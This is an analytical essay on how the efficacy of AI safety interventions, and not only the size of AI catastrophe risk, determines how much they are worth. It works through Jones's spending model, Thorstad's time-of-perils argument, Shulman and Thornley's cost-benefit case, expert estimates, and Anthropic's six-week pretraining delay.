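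Campaigning takes more time than voting and has a better chance of deciding the result. In his essay on elections, Wiblin guessed that a talented person who devoted a lifetime to a major global risk would be ten to a hundred times less likely to succeed than a campaign volunteer. Given his range for volunteers, that means a chance of between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion. His 2015 estimate gave a team member a chance of 1 in 16,667, which is 60 to 60,000 times as high. Anyone who relies on the comparison has to decide which of these people an AI safety researcher resembles.

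Greaves and MacAskill compare AI safety spending with everyday precautions. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. They argue that $1 billion of AI safety spending has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is higher than the risk of death on those trips.

This compares a baseline risk with a risk reduction. One in a million is the chance that the cyclist dies, and the helmet removes part of that risk. If it removes a third, the helmet has a 1 in 3 million chance of saving her life on that ride. The correction strengthens their case, since it means people wear helmets for an even smaller chance of benefit than one in a million. But someone would be making the same mistake if they argued that AI safety work must be reasonable because the danger from AI is greater than the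 danger of cycling. The work might remove a much smaller share of the danger than a helmet does.

Helmets and seat belts also have many chances to work. Someone who cycles 35 miles a week for 50 years faces a total risk of death of about 1 in 385, and a helmet that removes a third of that risk has roughly a 1 in 1,150 chance of saving her life. Similarly, an aviation rule that prevents one crash per 10 million flights prevents three or four crashes a year, and investigators can check whether crashes become rarer. A person working on AI safety, however, has only one career, and researchers can't compare thousands of worlds in which AI was or wasn't safe.

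Greaves and MacAskill concede that the comparison is weaker for individuals. They could find almost no ordinary precaution as unlikely to help as a $10,000 donation, which has a 1 in 10 billion chance. The closest was wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive, which has about a 1 in a billion chance of saving a life, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason. They suspect that people's intuitions about such small probabilities are unreliable. If so, that is equally a reason to distrust anyone who feels sure that the donation is worthwhile.

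Asteroid surveys are a closer match, because humanity can't learn from repeated extinctions. By 2012 NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million, which Buffon and Condorcet would both have ignored. Yet few people consider the survey a Pascal's mugging. How much it helps is still partly a guess, since Greaves and MacAskill assume that deflection and emergency preparations would remove 5% of the extinction risk from an approaching asteroid. But astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids they have still to find, while AI safety researchers have no comparable way to tell how much danger remains after a year's work.

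## Whether a high risk implies a good chance of preventing it

People who say that AI is too dangerous to be a Pascal's mugging usually assume that society has a good chance of averting a catastrophe if one is likely. Whether it does depends on why the risk is high. A $20 smoke alarm can do a lot for a house that is likely to burn down because it has no alarm, but it won't help if the house is already on fire and the nearest fire engine is an hour away.

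### Three assumptions about efficacy

The simplest assumption is that efficacy stays the same however large the risk is, as with the hypothetical treatment that removed a quarter of every patient's risk. The risk reduction then rises in proportion to p. This assumption is reasonable for some measures. For example, a company that cancels a dangerous model removes all the risk from that model, whether it was 1% or 90%.

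A second assumption is that a given effort shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by a fixed amount. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% risk has odds of 1 and a 99% risk has odds of 99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Subtracting 0.1 from the log-odds divides the odds by about 1.105. If the risk starts at 50%, the odds fall from 1 to 0.905 and the risk falls to 47.5%. If it starts at 99%, the odds fall from 99 to about 90 and the risk falls only to 98.9%.

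For a small shift s, the risk reduction is roughly

Δ ≈ p × (1 − p) × s.

The reduction is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. Similarly, a week of extra study helps a student on the borderline of passing an exam much more than one who is almost certain to pass or fail.

The third assumption is that the risk is high because the problem is hard, so that efficacy falls steeply as p rises. There is no standard formula for this, so this illustration uses an efficacy of 20% when p is close to zero and halves it for every 10 percentage points that p rises.

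| Baseline risk | Δ if efficacy is always 5% | Δ if the log-odds shift by 0.1 | Δ if efficacy halves every 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 points | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 99% | 5.0 points | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |

Someone who raises her estimate of the risk from 10% to 50% should therefore expect five times as much from the intervention on the first assumption and almost three times as much on the second. On the third, she should expect less than a third as much. One can also leave the relation open and choose p and e separately, as the economist Charles Jones does in a model of AI safety spending.

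### Working when survival looks unlikely

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, before somebody built an AI that killed everyone. He thought that even doubling the chance of survival would leave it close to zero. He suggested that people instead try to help humanity "die with dignity", which he measured by the log-odds of survival. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* describes this as replacing the goal that humanity survives the century with the goal that your own actions raise the log-odds that it does. The second goal, unlike the first, can be partly achieved.

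On a log-odds scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. But the first improvement lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and the second by about 17.

This makes no difference to someone who is only choosing between AI projects. She has one estimate of the baseline risk, and whichever project raises the log-odds of survival most also reduces the risk most. But it matters when she compares AI safety with malaria nets, or decides how much of her life to give up for AI safety. A participant in a later discussion on the same forum gave an extreme example, in which hard work raises the chance of survival from 1 in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros) to 5 in a googolplex. The work obviously isn't worth doing, even though the log-odds rise by 1.6, sixteen times the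 shift in the table.

The same person thought a 1 in 100 chance of survival would be far too high to justify giving up, and the arithmetic supports this. At a baseline risk of 99%, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would still save about 8 million of the 8 billion people alive, in expectation. A project that could really do that would be well worth doing, but Yudkowsky mostly doubted that any project could. He expected the alignment methods of the time to fail against a smarter system, which is closer to the third assumption than the second, even though he measured progress in log-odds. He also wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and had since eased off a little.

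*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the log-odds goal for the sake of argument but calls the slogan depressing. It proposes "playing to your outs" instead, a term from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win a losing hand. A card player knows which cards are left in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways AI might turn out well. Yudkowsky had warned against betting on a convenient assumption on the grounds that everyone is doomed without it, because people who do this once tend to keep doing it. A plan that needs five independent assumptions, each with a 1 in 5 chance of being true, has at most a 1 in 3,125 chance of working.

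The higher the baseline risk, the less a reckless plan can add to it. If the risk is already 99%, even a terrible plan can add at most 1 percentage point. Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't make every plan worth trying, because desperate plans usually do harm, partly by taking people and money from better work. If a plan with a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting catastrophe displaces work that had a 1 in 1,000 chance, humanity is worse off even though the plan did no direct damage.

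### A hard problem or a neglected one

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts possible scenarios by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are already largely sufficient, and a catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

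Anthropic expected its safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, it thought the research would hardly reduce the risk. It saw its job there as collecting evidence that safety methods don't work and warning governments and other institutions in time to stop development. So the Δ for research rises and then falls as the problem gets harder.

Two people can agree on p(doom) and still disagree completely about how much research would reduce it. Suppose the risk is zero in optimistic scenarios, 50% in intermediate ones and 100% in pessimistic ones. A research programme halves the risk in intermediate scenarios and does nothing in the others, while a worldwide halt removes 90% of the risk in every scenario.

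| Probability of optimistic / intermediate / pessimistic | Baseline risk | Δ from research | Δ from a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 60% / 0% | 30% | 15 points | 27 points |
| 70% / 0% / 30% | 30% | 0 points | 27 points |
| 0% / 20% / 80% | 90% | 5 points | 81 points |

The people in the first two rows have the same p(doom), but only the first has any reason to pay for the research. The person in the last row thinks catastrophe is three times as likely as the first person does, but expects a third of the benefit from research. The baseline risk is a good guide to the benefit of a halt, because a halt's efficacy is the same in every row, though getting the world to agree to one is a separate problem. So a rise in p can be a reason to move money from research to diplomacy without being a reason to spend more on both.

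Anthropic didn't say how likely it considered each scenario. When readers asked, a staff member said that opinions within the company varied widely, and that even a one in three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, has since written that he considers most current language models pretty well aligned (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). Jan Leike, who leads its Alignment Science team, thinks the problem "increasingly looks solvable" (*Alignment is not solved*, January 2026). Both believe the crucial test, overseeing systems smarter than people, is still to come. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike as saying researchers are still working "on easy mode".

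These opinions fit the intermediate scenarios best, and so do those of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Transformer, he has put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. He believes the right choices could make the risk very small, which implies that those choices would be highly effective. In the pessimistic case, where safe AI seemed impossible, he would be ready to stop.

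Many people think the risk is high mainly because so few people have tried to reduce it. The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says the field is "not on track" but calls the alignment of superhuman systems a solvable problem in machine learning. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies could build safe AI but won't without regulation, since they would have to make their systems millions of times safer. One participant in an online debate about alignment guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine learning research, done very well and at the right time, would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%, an efficacy of 90%.

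If these people are right, a high risk may even be a sign of high efficacy, because nobody has yet done the easy things. The first billion dollars might reduce the risk from 50% to 30%, and the next billion only from 30% to 27%. Both the risk and the efficacy of further spending would then fall as the work proceeds.

A high estimate of p is compatible with the problem being neglected or being impossible to solve. The results of attempts to solve it are better evidence of which is true. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into them than he had hoped. This is some evidence that the problem is neglected. But he also expects many methods to break down once models are far beyond human ability, and nobody can test that in advance.

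Some people argue for focusing on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives very soon, since a takeover is more likely in them and fewer people are preparing for them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* accepts both points but argues that longer timelines give people more time to build up resources before the critical period. A donor with $1 million may achieve more if advanced AI is ten years away and the risk of takeover is 20% than if it is one year away and the risk is 60%.

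### Becoming more optimistic

In January 2026 Bengio said his optimism about humanity's future had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt desperate and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio's work on Scientist AI changed his mind, and that he had become very confident that people could build systems without hidden goals within a reasonable number of years.

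His view of the remedy changed. He gave Goldman no probability of catastrophe, before or after, and his description of the danger was still alarming. AI agents had improved exponentially, as he had expected, and he worried that they would become less predictable as they gained autonomy. Companies were under irresistible pressure to build them. He also thought that a safe method would not be enough by itself, because people could misuse it for political ends.

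Bengio can therefore be more optimistic even if the baseline risk hasn't changed. If the risk without Scientist AI is 20%, and his estimate of the chance that the method works and companies adopt it in time rises from 1% to 10%, his overall risk estimate falls only from 19.8% to 18%. But the project's expected risk reduction rises tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 percentage points. Someone who followed only his p(doom) would see a small improvement and miss that the case for funding his work had become much stronger.

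In the same month, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. On his new estimate, further alignment research could reduce the risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points, compared with 40 to 50 on his old one. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who believes that current methods will be enough, had already quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

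A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly suggested that Anthropic's researchers keep going because they were doing a great job, and that everyone else find something different to do. Someone replied that current investment was working but that they expected the problem to get harder. An expert's growing optimism can therefore be a reason to give safety research more money, if the expert now thinks the research is more likely to work, or less money, if the expert now thinks the danger is smaller.

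### Estimates with and without a measure

The most direct way to find Δ is to ask the same person to estimate the risk with and without a measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the AI Futures Project, has come close to giving both estimates. In July 2026 he and five co-authors proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, doesn't arrive until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Their "Plan A" begins with a verified agreement between the United States and China.

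In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said he thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI under current conditions. Under Plan A, he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. If losing control counts as a total catastrophe, his estimates imply that the plan would lower the risk by at least 35 percentage points, an efficacy of at least 70%. The comparison is imperfect, because people might survive a loss of control, and a war over AI could be a catastrophe even if people kept control of it.

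Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening. An advocate estimating the value of a campaign for it also has to account for the chance of adoption. A campaign that raised that chance by one percentage point would reduce the risk by about 0.35 percentage points.

He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but he doubts that human researchers alone could solve it even in a decade. He is counting on a vast number of aligned, human-level AI researchers to solve it in a few years. He considers three months hopelessly short. If he is right, an intervention's efficacy depends heavily on its size. A second three-month delay might achieve as little as the first, while extending a pause from five years to ten could make a big difference.

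Survey researchers mostly ask experts about the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030, and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before the death toll got that high, so their forecasts already allowed for some intervention. A legislator who treated such a forecast as the risk without new rules would underestimate how much the rules could reduce the risk.

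A September 2026 survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked people to rate the risk of an AI catastrophe and also what level of risk was acceptable. Of those who answered both questions, 61% rated the risk at or above the level they would accept. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* adds that respondents had little confidence in current or proposed measures. That is an opinion about whether the measures would work, but not a numerical estimate of their effect. The 61% figure is not one either, because it would be equally compatible with a treaty that removed half the risk and one that removed none. Surveys that ask how much a named law or treaty would lower the risk seem to be rare, though asking would take only one more question.

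### When the danger never ends

A high risk can also make prevention less valuable without making it less effective, by reducing what there is to save. Bostrom's argument for tiny risk reductions relies on the enormous number of people who may live in the future. But if humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long enough for most of those people to be born.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts with a simple model from Toby Ord in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, it gains v now, an expected (1 − r) × v in the next century, (1 − r)² × v in the one after that, and so on. The sum is v / r. At a risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, and at 2% it is worth fifty.

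Now let somebody remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, and survival is worth v / r, so the gain is

f × r × (v / r) = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out when an intervention removes a fixed share of it. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of a future worth five centuries by 10 percentage points, and halving a 2% risk raises the chance of a future worth fifty centuries by one point. Both are worth half a century. Removing all of this century's risk gains only one century of value. If an intervention instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk makes it less valuable. A one-point reduction is worth a twentieth of a century at 20% risk and half a century at 2%.

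Thorstad's model undermines the idea of a threshold probability. The threshold formula treats the loss L as independent of the baseline risk p, but in his model L is v / p. This makes p × e × L equal to e × v, so whether an intervention of a given efficacy and cost is worth carrying out does not depend on the baseline risk.

Thorstad finds that more generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If later centuries are more valuable in proportion to how far off they are, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half of this century's value when the risk is 20% per century, and five times its value when the risk is 2%. If an intervention instead removes a tenth of the risk in every century forever, it is worth only five-ninths of this century's value when the risk is 20%.

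The conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Let the dangerous period last N centuries and let V be the value of the safe future that follows. Nearly all the gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then

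f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V.

The first part, f × r, is the chance that the intervention saves humanity this century. The next part is the chance that humanity also survives the remaining dangerous centuries. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 16 centuries. The same reduction is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do a great deal to protect herself if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time she has.

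With this formula, whether a higher risk makes action more valuable depends on how long the danger lasts. If it lasts only this century, the gain rises in proportion to r. If it lasts two centuries, the gain is proportional to r × (1 − r), which is highest when r is 50%, as it is when effort shifts the log-odds. If it lasts ten centuries, the gain is highest when r is 10%, so anyone who already puts the risk above 10% should value prevention less if she raises her estimate.

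Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly. People worry about extinction this century because of powerful new technologies, and later technologies will presumably be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. He has more respect for an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to deflect them towards it.

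In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority capable of managing every other risk. This is the most important case for arguments about AI. If superintelligence arrives within a few years and a safe one could protect humanity from later dangers, the time of perils is very short, and a high risk makes prevention more valuable as long as interventions remain effective. People who rely on the value of the distant future need a reason like this to think that humanity will be safe once it survives AI.

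For people who care only about those already alive, the value of preventing extinction doesn't depend on the dangers of later centuries. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would save 160 million of them in expectation, and cutting a 2% risk by a tenth would save 16 million.

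## How the chance of success changes what is worth spending

American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) applies that figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person in the United States, about $85,000. Jones reasons that if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year to avoid it could be appropriate.

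The $100,000 is what removing the whole 1% risk is worth per person, and Jones adds that it has to be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is therefore worth up to $10,000 a person.

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, but this comparison leaves out efficacy. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. But whether giving up 4% of GDP was worthwhile depends on how many deaths the lockdowns and other precautions prevented, and Jones says there is little sense that it was the right amount.

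### The risk, the removable part and the price of removing it

In Jones's model, a single danger arrives after ten years. Until then, society chooses what share of GDP to spend each year on reducing it, and gives up the same amount of consumption. Three numbers describe the danger and how much spending can reduce it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| δ0 (delta zero) | The baseline risk: the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% |
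| φ (phi) | The share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% |
| ξ (xi) | The share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% |

In the main case, half of the 1% risk stays whatever anyone spends. One year's GDP removes half of the other half, a second year's worth removes half of what is left, and so on. If society spends g years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

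δ0 × (1 − φ) + δ0 × φ × (1 − ξ)^g.

The efficacy of the whole programme is therefore φ × (1 − (1 − ξ)^g), which depends on the budget as well as on φ and ξ. Jones finds the budget at which another dollar spent on safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption. In the main case, it is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 1.58 years' worth of GDP over the decade. Spending that much removes two-thirds of the removable risk, so total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%.

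He then changes one number at a time. The baseline risk is 1% in every row.

| Change from the main case | Best budget, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| φ = 20% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| φ = 80% | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| ξ = 20% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| ξ = 80% | 12.5% | 0.57% |

More effective methods can be a reason to spend less, which is why the best budget in the last row is smaller than in the main case. With ξ at 80%, the programme removes 87% of the removable risk for 12.5% of GDP a year, and too little risk remains to justify spending more.

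In these results, efficacy matters about as much as the value of a life does. Increasing φ from 20% to 80% raises the budget from 5.9% to 20.8% of GDP, while increasing the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million raises it from 8.3% to 20.2%.

Jones also makes a rougher estimate before he solves the model. He assumes, as a cautious lower limit, that spending 1% more on safety would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its size. With the same 1% baseline risk, it would then be worth spending only about 1.8% of GDP. In the solved main case, spending 1% more reduces the risk by 0.275% of its size, more than 27 times as much, so the budget is much larger.

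### When a 1% risk justifies no spending

The best budget is zero if even the first dollar does less good than it would do as ordinary consumption. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP is society's willingness to pay to remove all of the removable risk, in years of income. Jones values the life an average American would have left after ten years, discounted to the present, at roughly 120 years of consumption. One per cent of that is 1.2 years, and only half of the risk is removable, so WTP is 0.6 years. Multiplying 0.5 by 10 by 0.6 gives 3, far above 1, so spending is worthwhile.

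Suppose that spending could remove only a tenth of the risk. WTP falls to 0.12 and the result to 0.6, so the best budget is zero, even though the risk is still 1%. Cutting ξ from 50% to 10% has the same effect.

In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that people don't need to believe the probability of catastrophe is 90% to want to act, and that even 1% would justify economically large measures. In his model, a 1% risk justifies such measures if half of it can be removed, but not if only a tenth can.

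The exact equation for the best budget contains the risk, δ0, and the removable share of it, φ, only as a product. People can therefore disagree widely about p(doom) and still favor the same budget. A 1% risk of which half is removable, a 5% risk of which a tenth is removable, and a 50% risk of which a hundredth is removable all have a product of 0.5%, so each justifies spending 15.8% of GDP. In each case, the spending reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, from 1% to 0.67%, from 5% to 4.67%, or from 50% to 49.67%.

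Higher stakes can make up for low efficacy. The main case counts only the interests of people alive now. Jones estimates that the value of survival triples if those people also care about one future generation of the same size. The best budget in the main case then rises to 29.5% of GDP. In the case with φ at 10%, the result of the test rises from 0.6 to 1.8, so some spending becomes worthwhile again. Adding enough future generations would justify spending at any φ above zero, which brings back the problem of the mugger. The selfish version is therefore better for judging whether a safety programme works well enough to pay for.

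### Ten million combinations of guesses

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Jones solved the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The baseline risk ranged from 0% to 2%, φ from 0% to 100%, and ξ from 0% to 99%. The value of a life and the time until the danger arrives also varied.

The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of American GDP, or $310 billion a year, in 65.1%. Fewer than 2% of the runs fell in between. A modest change in how effective someone thinks the spending would be can therefore move her best budget from zero to more than $310 billion a year, or back.

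The 8.1% is an average that includes all the zeros, while the 15.8% is for the main case alone. The working paper's conclusion makes the two easier to confuse because it describes the main-case assumptions and then gives the budget as "more than 8%" of GDP.

When Jones let the baseline risk go as high as 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7% of GDP but was still zero in 12.8% of the runs. Gilson explains the zeros as cases in which the risk is negligible or efforts to reduce it would be ineffective. A better method of reducing the risk would help only in the second case.

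Jones released the working paper in March 2025. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), has the same main figures: $100,000 a person to avoid a 1% risk, perhaps 5% of GDP a year over two decades, and at least 1% a year in most of the cases he considered.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the $100,000. A person who gives up 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years pays about $134,000. In return, her risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. She pays about four times what the extra safety is worth to her, and more than removing the entire risk would be worth.

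The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the working paper. Jones counts all ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls. But when he weighs that reduction against lost consumption, he values life in years of consumption and counts only one year of the loss. Counting the loss in all ten years lowers the test result in the main case from 3 to 0.3 and makes the best budget zero. A budget of 15.8% would then need a baseline risk of 10%.

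The same correction multiplies the threshold probability for spending anything at all by ten. These thresholds come from the exact equation, with ξ set to 50%.

| Removable share (φ) | Threshold with one year's cost | Threshold with ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 1% | 12% | None |

In the bottom-right cell the threshold would be 118%, so even certain extinction wouldn't justify the spending. Most of the 10 million runs would also come out at zero. Jones's percentages are therefore safer to use for comparing assumptions than as a recommended budget. His finding that δ0 and φ matter only through their product still holds after the correction.

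The corrected result looks discouraging because Jones assumes that safety is extremely expensive. In his main case, removing a quarter of the total risk costs a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, and the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would remove 1%, roughly 900 times as much. If spending were anywhere near that effective, the first few billion dollars would be well worth spending even if the risk were far below 1%.

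### Assumptions about what money can do

A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* ("ooms" are orders of magnitude, so the claimed shortfall is more than a thousandfold) had seen only a summary of Jones's paper and asked how much risk reduction Jones assumed per dollar. Jones had no measurements to use, so he chose a wide range of values and took roughly the middle for his main case.

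The results depend heavily on the range chosen for φ. If φ is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the chance that it is below 10% is one in ten. Someone less confident might think φ equally likely to lie between 0.1% and 1%, between 1% and 10%, or between 10% and 100%. For that person the chance is two in three, and far more of the runs would end at zero. No evidence supports either range, though the second seems more natural for someone who doesn't know even roughly how hard the problem is.

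Jones's formula also makes the first dollar only slightly more effective than the next. But people presumably start with the best opportunities, such as a neglected security flaw that costs $1 million to fix. If there are only a few such opportunities and nothing else is worth funding, the right budget is small but not zero, which Jones's formula can't represent. When his formula gives an optimal budget of zero, that result is therefore better evidence against spending hundreds of billions of dollars than against spending the first million.

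He also draws the baseline risk and the removable share, φ, independently of each other. If the risk is high because the problem is hard, a higher risk should come with a lower φ. With his ranges, the removable risk averages 0.5% when the two are independent. It would average 0.33% if the highest risks always had the lowest φ, and 0.67% if they always had the highest φ, as they might if the risk were high mainly because the problem was neglected.

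The model also assumes that spending never makes things worse, whereas the forum commenter feared that $100 billion a year would do more harm than good. If it did, Δ would be negative and no amount would be worth spending.

Finally, everyone in the model pays at once. If only one of 300 million Americans gave up 15.8% of her income, she would bear her full cost but get about a 300-millionth of the safety that everyone's spending would buy. Jones's figures are about what a government should spend, and they give no reason for a person to make the same sacrifice alone. He told Gilson that AI companies face a similar problem. Each company reasons that slowing down wouldn't change what happens, so it may as well stay in the race. He suggested international agreements like those on nuclear weapons and a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research. Both would bind everyone at the same time.

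### One catastrophe in a thousand worlds

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also argue for government spending without relying on future generations, but their arithmetic is much simpler. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of about 17% over the next century, or 1.85% over the next decade.

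Shulman and Thornley list measures that the United States could take against all three dangers, including prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, arms control and AI safety research. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over the decade and assume that the measures would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the measures would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. With a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion today, still well above the cost.

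The programme breaks even at a reduction of 0.062 percentage points, so an estimate of 0.1 leaves little room for error. But Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is a better estimate, and the other assumptions are cautious. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a discount rate of 3% and the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are 20 times the cost.

To defend the 0.1, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that look the same as ours, as far as anyone can tell. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds, which they call a low bar. This is a clear way to think about the chance of averting a catastrophe, because it counts only worlds in which the measures make the difference. But on their own estimate, a catastrophe happens in only 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds. The measures would have to prevent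 it in one of those, an efficacy of 5.4%, and in five to match their preferred estimate. The measures may be that effective, but the claim sounds less modest in these terms than as one in 1,000.

The arithmetic is also of little use for judging AI spending alone. AI safety and governance take at most $10 billion of the $319.6 billion on their list, and nearly all the rest goes to pandemics. There is no separate estimate of what the $10 billion would achieve. At their prices, it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000, which is about 0.15% of the AI risk that Ord's figure implies for the decade.

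For pandemics, they can base their estimate of the risk on history rather than judgement. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as Covid-19 in a century, so the risk is around 1% a year, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Lowering the annual risk by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost. That would be a 20% cut in the baseline risk, which they consider easily achievable. They still have to guess how well the measures would work, but the guess concerns vaccines and laboratories, which people have used for decades.

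Jones uses a similar value for a life and a similar baseline risk to Shulman and Thornley. They differ most over how much of the risk spending would remove. Under Jones's main-case assumptions, $400 billion would remove about 0.45% of it, a twelfth of the 5.4% that Shulman and Thornley assume. This gap doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. If Jones's figure is right, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would have benefits of only $53 billion, and the government shouldn't fund it.

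### Six weeks of delay

Companies can also give up time to improve safety, as Anthropic did when it delayed training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on 30 November 2026, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security, so it moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay, which was at least six weeks. Amodei called it very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

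Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, using a model of how AI development speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research. This estimate is the median of the simulated outcomes, so the postponement is shorter in half of them.

A six-week training delay postpones superintelligence by only a few days because only the large training run stops. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas and improving methods in the meantime, and the next run benefits from what they learn. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to study Amodei's other measure, the waiting period. They explain that researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Even so, they find that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days, far more than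 the six-week training delay does. This is probably because the wait applies to every new model, while the training delay happens once.

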